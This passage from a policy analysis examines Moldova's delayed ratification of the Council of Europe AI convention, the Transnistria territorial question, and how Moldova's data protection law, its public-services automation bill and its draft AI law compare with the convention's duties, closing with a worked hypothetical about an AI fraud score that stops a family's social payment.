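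Moldova also leaves some treaties unratified for many years even when they would require little of it. It signed the revised European convention on animals in international transport in Chișinău on 6 November 2003, during its first chairmanship of the Committee of Ministers. The government did not send a ratification bill to the President until the summer of 2026. The agriculture ministry writes in the Moldovan government's *Cu privire la aprobarea proiectului de lege pentru ratificarea Convenției europene* (2026) that Moldova needed no new laws or institutions to apply the convention, and that ratification was part of the country's programme for joining the EU. Parliament ratified it on 24 August, according to Moldpres' *Parlamentul a ratificat două convenții europene privind protecția și bunăstarea animalelor*. The EU timetable probably prompted the ratification after almost 23 years.

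Political turnover may also have delayed ratification. Veronica Mihailov-Moraru, who signed the AI convention as justice minister, no longer held the post by March 2026, when Vladislav Cojuhari's name appeared on the data protocol bill. Vasile Tofan had replaced Alexandru Munteanu, the prime minister named on that bill, by the time of the animal transport bill in July. But these changes did not stop other treaties from advancing. Moldpres' *Parlamentul a ratificat în prima lectură Convenția Consiliului Europei privind coproducția* reports that the convention on television series, which Popșoi signed in May, had passed its first reading by 30 July.

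Parliament does not seem reluctant to ratify digital treaties either. On the same day as the animal transport vote, it ratified a second protocol to the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which gives investigators faster access to electronic evidence held abroad. Moldpres' *Republica Moldova va beneficia de acces mai rapid la probe electronice* reports that Moldova reserved the right not to apply one article to its citizens' traffic data.

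The AI convention is not yet in force, but that is a weak excuse for waiting. Moldova went ahead with the data protocol before it was in force, when by the justice ministry's count it had 33 of the 38 ratifications it needed. A government gains little by hurrying to join a treaty that binds nobody, but if every signatory reasons this way, the convention will never take effect.

### Territorial declarations and Transnistria

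If Moldova ratifies, it will have to decide what to do about Transnistria, a strip of land mostly on the east bank of the Dniester. Separatist authorities have run the region since a short war in 1992, and Russian troops are stationed there. The region is part of Moldova under international law, but the government in Chișinău has no practical way to inspect an AI system that the police in Tiraspol, the region's main city, might use.

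Article 32 of the convention lets a state specify, when it signs or deposits its ratification, where the convention will apply. The state can extend the coverage later by a further declaration. When Ukraine signed in May 2025, it used this article to declare that the convention would not apply to territory under Russian occupation. The exclusion is to last until Russia's aggression has ended completely and Ukraine has regained control of its border and restored constitutional order in that territory. The EU used the article to declare that the convention applies wherever the EU treaties do.

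Moldova made no such declaration when it signed, but it can still make one on ratifying, as it has done with earlier treaties. When it ratified the European Convention on Human Rights in 1997, it declared that, until the conflict was settled, it could not guarantee compliance in the area that the separatist authorities controlled. When it ratified the cybercrime convention in 2009, it limited the treaty's application to the territory under its effective control.

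Moldova does not always do this. The agriculture ministry planned no reservations or declarations in the animal transport file, and the justice ministry planned none for the data protocol. But the AI convention is closer to the human rights treaties, and Ukraine has already provided wording that Moldova could adapt.

Such a declaration would protect Moldova from being held responsible under the AI convention for what happens in Tiraspol, but it would do less to limit Moldova's obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Moldova's 1997 declaration was too general to be a valid reservation. In its 2004 judgment in *Ilașcu and Others v. Moldova and Russia*, the court held that Moldova must still take the diplomatic, economic, judicial and other measures in its power to protect the rights of people in the region. If separatist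 police used face recognition to find and detain a critic, the critic could still bring a case against Moldova in Strasbourg despite the Article 32 declaration.

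## How Moldova's AI legislation compares with the convention, 2025 to 2026

In December 2026 Moldova still had no AI law in force. Anyone harmed by an AI system had to rely mainly on data protection law, which Parliament had recently rewritten on the EU model. Two bills would add rules specifically for AI. The government prepared the first, on public services, in spring 2026. The second, the draft AI law, was open for public comment until 8 December.

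Moldova is doing nearly all of this work to join the EU. The government's National Accession Programme for 2025–2029 schedules the laws Moldova needs before it can join, and Tribuna's *Proiectul de lege privind inteligența artificială* (2026) lists the draft AI law as part of it. Where Moldovan rules match the convention, it is usually because the EU requires something similar.

### Data protection: in force since 23 August 2026

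The general law is Parliament's *Lege privind protecția datelor cu caracter personal* (2024), known as Law 195/2024. Its Article 22 closely follows the EU's data protection regulation. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based exclusively on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a legal act authorises it. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least offer human intervention and let the person give their point of view and contest the decision. In the third case, the usual one for a public authority, the safeguards are whatever the authorising act provides.

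Organisations that take such decisions must tell people so and give them useful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. They have a month to answer a request for this information, or three months if the request is complex. People can complain to the National Centre for Personal Data Protection, go to court and claim damages for material or moral harm.

The Centre can fine public bodies as well as companies. The maximum fine for breaching these rights is 2 million lei (about €100,000) or, for a company, 2% of its turnover if that is more. But in the law's first year an offender pays only 10% of the fine the Centre sets, and 40% in the second. A ministry that received the maximum fine before August 2027 would pay 200,000 lei. The Centre wanted people to think first of responsibility and prevention, according to Moldpres's *New rules on personal data protection enter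 into force in Moldova*.

The word "exclusively" weakens Article 22, because an authority can argue that the article does not apply once an official has signed the decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Moldovan courts do not have to follow that judgment, but they would have good reason to, since the Moldovan rule has the same source. The convention's article on remedies avoids the problem by also covering decisions that AI "substantially informed".

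A separate law covers the police and other bodies that fight crime. The President promulgated Law 160 of 30 July 2026 on 14 August by *Decret pentru promulgarea Legii privind protecția datelor cu caracter personal* (2026), and the law has applied since 23 August. The headline "two laws, not one" in *JustPresso* (2026), from the Legal Resources Centre from Moldova (CRJM), a civil society group, refers to this separation.

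The justice ministry drafted Law 160 to carry out action 25 in Chapter 23 of the accession programme. The draft followed an EU directive that forbids the police from making solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects, unless a law authorises such decisions and guarantees at least human intervention. In its comments on the draft, the European Business Association objected that it could see no reason for leaving out the directive's clause that lets countries give people stronger protection than the directive's minimum.

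### The bill on AI in public services

The second measure is a government bill, *Lege privind modificarea Legii nr.234/2021 cu privire la serviciile publice* (2026), to amend Moldova's 2021 law on public services. Rudenco's *Government agencies will be authorized to use AI in service delivery* gives the planned starting date as 1 January 2027, with some provisions waiting for EU accession. There was no sign by early December that Parliament had voted on the bill.

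The bill would make automation the normal way to deliver a service. If an authority can reduce a service to fixed steps, it would have to provide it automatically, with no human approving or delivering the result. The authority would have to tell people that it had used automated means. They could ask an identifiable employee to recheck the process without automated tools, and they could contest the result under the Administrative Code.

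The government's text bans fully automatic decisions to withdraw a benefit only if the benefit is the recipient's main means of subsistence. Press summaries made the ban sound broader. Rudenco, for example, lists "stopping social payments" among the decisions that a machine could not take alone. The ban also covers restrictions on personal liberty, cases about the custody or protection of children or vulnerable people, and cases where the input data are incomplete, contradictory or from an unverified source. In all these cases, the system could prepare the file and recommend an outcome, but an identifiable employee would have to decide.

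Another condition in the bill would let authorities use "automated means, including AI systems" only if these ran exclusively on predetermined rules. The convention's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. Read strictly, the condition would therefore exclude nearly all AI as the convention defines it, such as a system that had learned from old case files. Most systems that met the condition would fall outside the convention.

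That reading would protect people well, but the drafters probably didn't intend it, since the bill would also require authorities to consider using AI before they set up a new service. A looser reading might let AI extract data from a scanned form as long as fixed rules determined the outcome. Parliament would do well to settle this before voting, because the strict reading bans most of what people now call AI from the process, while the looser one leaves much to the authority's discretion.

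### The draft AI law

Earlier in 2026 the European Commission advised Moldova to suspend adoption of its general AI law that year, because the EU was about to simplify its own AI Act. Rudenco reports in *European Commission has put the brakes on the AI Law in Moldova* that Michelle Iliev, the state secretary responsible for digitalisation, saw "no point in making a double effort". The EU amended the AI Act in July, and on 24 November the economic development ministry (MDED) announced a draft based on the amended version.

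Moldpres's *MDED propune cadrul legal privind utilizarea inteligenței artificiale* gives the fullest account of the draft. The draft would give people the right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, to ask for an explanation of important decisions made with its help, and to complain. An authority that used AI in a decision would have to notify the person concerned. A human would have to make any decision with legal effects and accept responsibility for it.

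Tribuna describes the last rule more narrowly, as a ban on *unfavourable* decisions that a public institution takes by exclusively automated means. Favourable decisions, such as registering a company or granting a child allowance, also have legal effects. Under Moldpres's version, an official would therefore have to decide every such case, and the fully automatic services in the public services bill would be unlawful from 2028. Under Tribuna's version, an institution could approve applications automatically but not refuse them. This version is easier to reconcile with the government's plans and still protects people where they most need it.

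The law would enter into force on 1 January 2028 and apply in stages:

- From 1 January 2028 it would ban subliminal manipulation, social scoring, abusive biometric surveillance, emotion recognition at work and at school, and intimate deepfakes made without consent.
- From 2029 it would require transparency, including labels on deepfakes, and give people the right to an explanation. A regulatory sandbox would open by 1 January 2029.
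- Companies' other obligations would phase in until 2031.

The National Agency for Regulation in Communications (ARCOM) would coordinate enforcement and act as the single point of contact. Companies that used banned practices would risk fines of up to 2 million lei or 1% of global turnover, while the AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of turnover. According to Popa (2026), in *Companiile care manipulează cu inteligența artificială riscă amenzi*, the maximum for other breaches would be 1.5 million lei or 0.75%, and in the first three years the authorities would concentrate on warnings and deadlines for correcting breaches.

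These bans, fines and company obligations come from the AI Act, not from the convention. The rule that a human must decide also goes further than the convention requires.

The ministry did not present the draft as a step towards the convention. Its announcement, as Moldpres and Tribuna report it, refers only to the AI Act and the accession programme. The government's *Conceptul Programului Național privind Inteligența Artificială și Guvernanța Datelor pentru anii 2026-2030*, the ministry's plan for a national AI programme, discusses alignment with the AI Act at some length but never mentions the convention, which Moldova signed in 2024. The ministry's earlier White Paper took the same approach. The omission does no legal harm, since a state can meet a treaty duty with a law it passed for another reason, but somebody will eventually have to check the draft against the convention article by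 article.

### Duty by duty

The table compares the convention's main duties with Moldovan measures as of early December 2026. The right-hand column lists only bills and plans, which nobody could yet rely on.

| Convention duty | Law in force | Bills and plans |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic processes (Art. 5) | General election law; a state centre against disinformation | Ban on subliminal manipulation from 2028; deepfake labels from 2029 |
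| Transparency and oversight (Art. 8) | Partly met: notice of solely automated decisions | Notice of AI use and human oversight of high-risk systems |
| Accountability (Art. 9) | Partly met: damages for unlawful use of personal data | A named official responsible for the decision |
| Equality (Art. 10) | General anti-discrimination law | Ban on social scoring; no reported measure on older inequalities |
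| Privacy (Art. 11) | Met in the main by Laws 195 and 160 | – |
| Reliability (Art. 12) | Data accuracy and security only | Company obligations, phased in until 2031 |
| Controlled testing (Art. 13) | Not found | Sandbox by 1 January 2029 |
| Remedies (Art. 14) | Partly met: complaint, court action and damages, but the right to know the logic is limited | Explanation and complaint in the draft AI law; a new check by an employee in the services bill |
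| Procedural safeguards (Art. 15) | Partly met for solely automated decisions | Human decision-maker; notice to people dealing with AI |
| Risk management (Art. 16) | Partly met for personal data | AI Act rules, in stages; bans from 2028 |
| Children and vulnerable people (Art. 18) | Rules on children's consent and on clear information for them | Human decision in child protection cases |
| Public consultation (Art. 19) | Met in general terms by the 2008 transparency law | Draft law on public participation |
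| Digital literacy (Art. 20) | No specific AI measure found | Courses and a national programme |
| Independent oversight (Art. 26) | Data protection Centre, for personal data only | ARCOM |

Most of the "partly met" ratings arise because Law 195 focuses on personal data, while the convention focuses on how AI systems can affect people's rights. The two overlap heavily when an authority assesses one person, but much less when, for example, a city uses AI to decide which districts get road repairs, or someone floods social media with fabricated videos of a candidate.

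The same limit applies to risk management. Law 195 requires organisations to take measures that fit the likelihood and severity of the risks to people's rights, and to update them when necessary. This is close to the language of Article 16, but the duty concerns how organisations process personal data. The public services bill would add tests with real users before an authority launches or changes a service, but their stated purpose is to make the service simple and intuitive. Such tests could easily miss a system that wrongly rejects applicants from one ethnic group.

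### Security exemptions

On national security, the law in force is stricter than the convention in one respect. The convention exempts AI activities that protect national security interests. Law 195 exempts only personal data classed as a state secret, and only as far as this is necessary and proportionate for security and defence. The justice ministry used the same wording in its draft of the law on crime data. An intelligence service that bought ordinary commercial data and analysed it with AI could therefore come under Moldovan data protection law, even though the convention would exempt it.

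Parliament can still use other laws to restrict the rights to information, access and human intervention. It may do so for national security, public safety or important economic interests, which expressly include social security, as long as the restriction is proportionate and respects the essence of people's rights. The draft AI law may bring a wider exemption, since the AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

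### Elections

The draft AI law would help against election deepfakes, but its duty to label them would start only in 2029, after the local elections expected in 2027 and the presidential election expected in autumn 2028. The ban on manipulation would already apply in 2028, but it covers subliminal techniques, and a fake recording of a candidate confessing to bribery is not subliminal. Moldova has dealt with large Russian disinformation campaigns in recent elections, so it might reasonably start the labelling duty earlier.

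Article 5 specifies none of this, and Moldova could point to its election law and the Centre for Strategic Communication and Countering Disinformation, which Parliament created in 2023. Neither Moldpres nor Tribuna reports a rule on elections in the draft AI law.

### Consultation and digital literacy

Moldova has a 2008 law on transparency in decision-making, and the government is drafting a replacement, *Lege privind participarea publică în procesul decizional*, to strengthen people's right to take part. The ministry's forum for AI policy, a sub-council of officials, academics and companies, first met on 30 April 2026, as Kalak reports in *Special body will promote AI ecosystem in Moldova*. The programme concept adds civil associations to its members.

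The ministry gave the public only two weeks to comment on the AI law, and asked for comments on the national AI programme for 2027–2030 at the same time, according to Jurnal TV's *Republica Moldova urmează să adopte cadrul legal*. This would probably comply with Article 19 of the convention, which requires consultation only "as appropriate". The process after comments close is a bigger worry, because CRJM wrote that some EU-related reforms Parliament adopted on 24 and 25 August raised questions about legislative transparency.

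In a paper on digital public services, Promo-LEX (2025), a Moldovan civil society group, considered using AI to sort information requests, petitions and consultation responses so that officials would have more time to write good answers. The idea is sensible, but if such a system regularly filtered out badly written submissions, the convention's duties on equality and democratic participation would apply to the consultation itself.

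Moldova has little law on digital literacy, but its plans are enough to meet Article 20. The education ministry is preparing AI courses for adults and civil servants, according to Rudenco in *Platform for AI policy coordination launched in Moldova*. The national programme has an initial budget of about 46.8 million lei (€2.3 million), which must also pay for digital public services and support for innovation. The concept covers schools, universities and retraining but does not mention judges, whom the convention's drafters had particularly in mind.

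### Is ARCOM independent enough?

Moldova's government reports in its accession documents that a 2025 law transposed the European Electronic Communications Code. The code requires national communications regulators, such as ARCOM, to act independently and not to take instructions in their telecoms work. If the AI law extended those guarantees to ARCOM's new tasks, the agency could probably meet the convention's standard, at least formally.

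ARCOM would face a harder test when it had to investigate a ministry such as MDED, which both promotes AI in government and wrote the draft law. Neither Moldpres nor Popa reports whether ARCOM could fine a ministry. The data protection Centre can fine ministries, and Law 195 lists the grounds for removing its director and requires a majority of all elected deputies for the removal. These are the kinds of guarantees to look for in the AI law.

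ARCOM will also need people who understand welfare, policing and discrimination, but its first AI task seems to focus more on local industry. In Moldpres's *Republica Moldova pregătește o lege pentru protejarea cetățenilor de deepfake-uri*, Iliev describes a first stage in which Moldova names the supervisor and sets up a register of AI products developed locally, mainly by IT companies for export or business use. The register would be useful to industry, but it could leave out the systems most likely to affect Moldovans' rights, such as foreign software that a government agency has bought.

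### When a family's social payment stops

Suppose a family in Soroca receives a monthly social payment. The agency that pays it uses an AI system trained on past fraud cases, and the system gives the family a high risk score. An official looks at the score, spends perhaps a minute on the file and stops the payment.

Under the law in force in December 2026, the family could ask the agency to provide its personal data and correct any mistakes. It could also challenge the decision under the Administrative Code. But it might never learn about the score. The agency would say that an official had made the decision, so Article 22 did not apply and the agency did not have to explain the system's logic. If the family did find out about the score, it could reply, following *SCHUFA*, that the score had in effect decided the case, but it would then have to persuade the Centre or a court. The Centre has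 30 days for a preliminary examination and up to a year for an investigation, and the family would be without the money during that time.

If the official had not looked at the file at all, the family would be in a much stronger position, because the agency would have to show that a legal act authorised the automatic decision and protected the family's interests.

If the public services bill applied, the agency would have to tell the family about the automated process, and the family could ask a named employee to redo the check without automated tools. If the payment was the family's main means of subsistence, an employee would have to make the final decision from the start. A family with one modest wage might fail that test and still be unable to pay its rent without the benefit. The family might do better to argue that the agency should not have used the system, because the system had learned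 its criteria from old cases and did not follow predetermined rules. The bill contains no right to an explanation of the score.

From 2028, the draft AI law would require a human to take the decision and answer for it, as the official in Soroca arguably did. The family could demand an explanation of AI's role only from 2029. It could also complain, presumably to ARCOM, though in the early years this might lead only to a warning to the agency.

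Articles 14 and 15 of the convention would require Moldova to give the family stronger rights than it has now. Because the score substantially informed the decision, the family would be entitled to enough information to contest it, and its right to challenge the decision under the Administrative Code would have to work in practice. The draft AI law could provide most of this from 2029 if its right to an explanation covered decisions that officials sign. If "important decisions made with AI" were read to cover only those to which the official added nothing, the family's claim would still fail because the official had spent a minute on the file.
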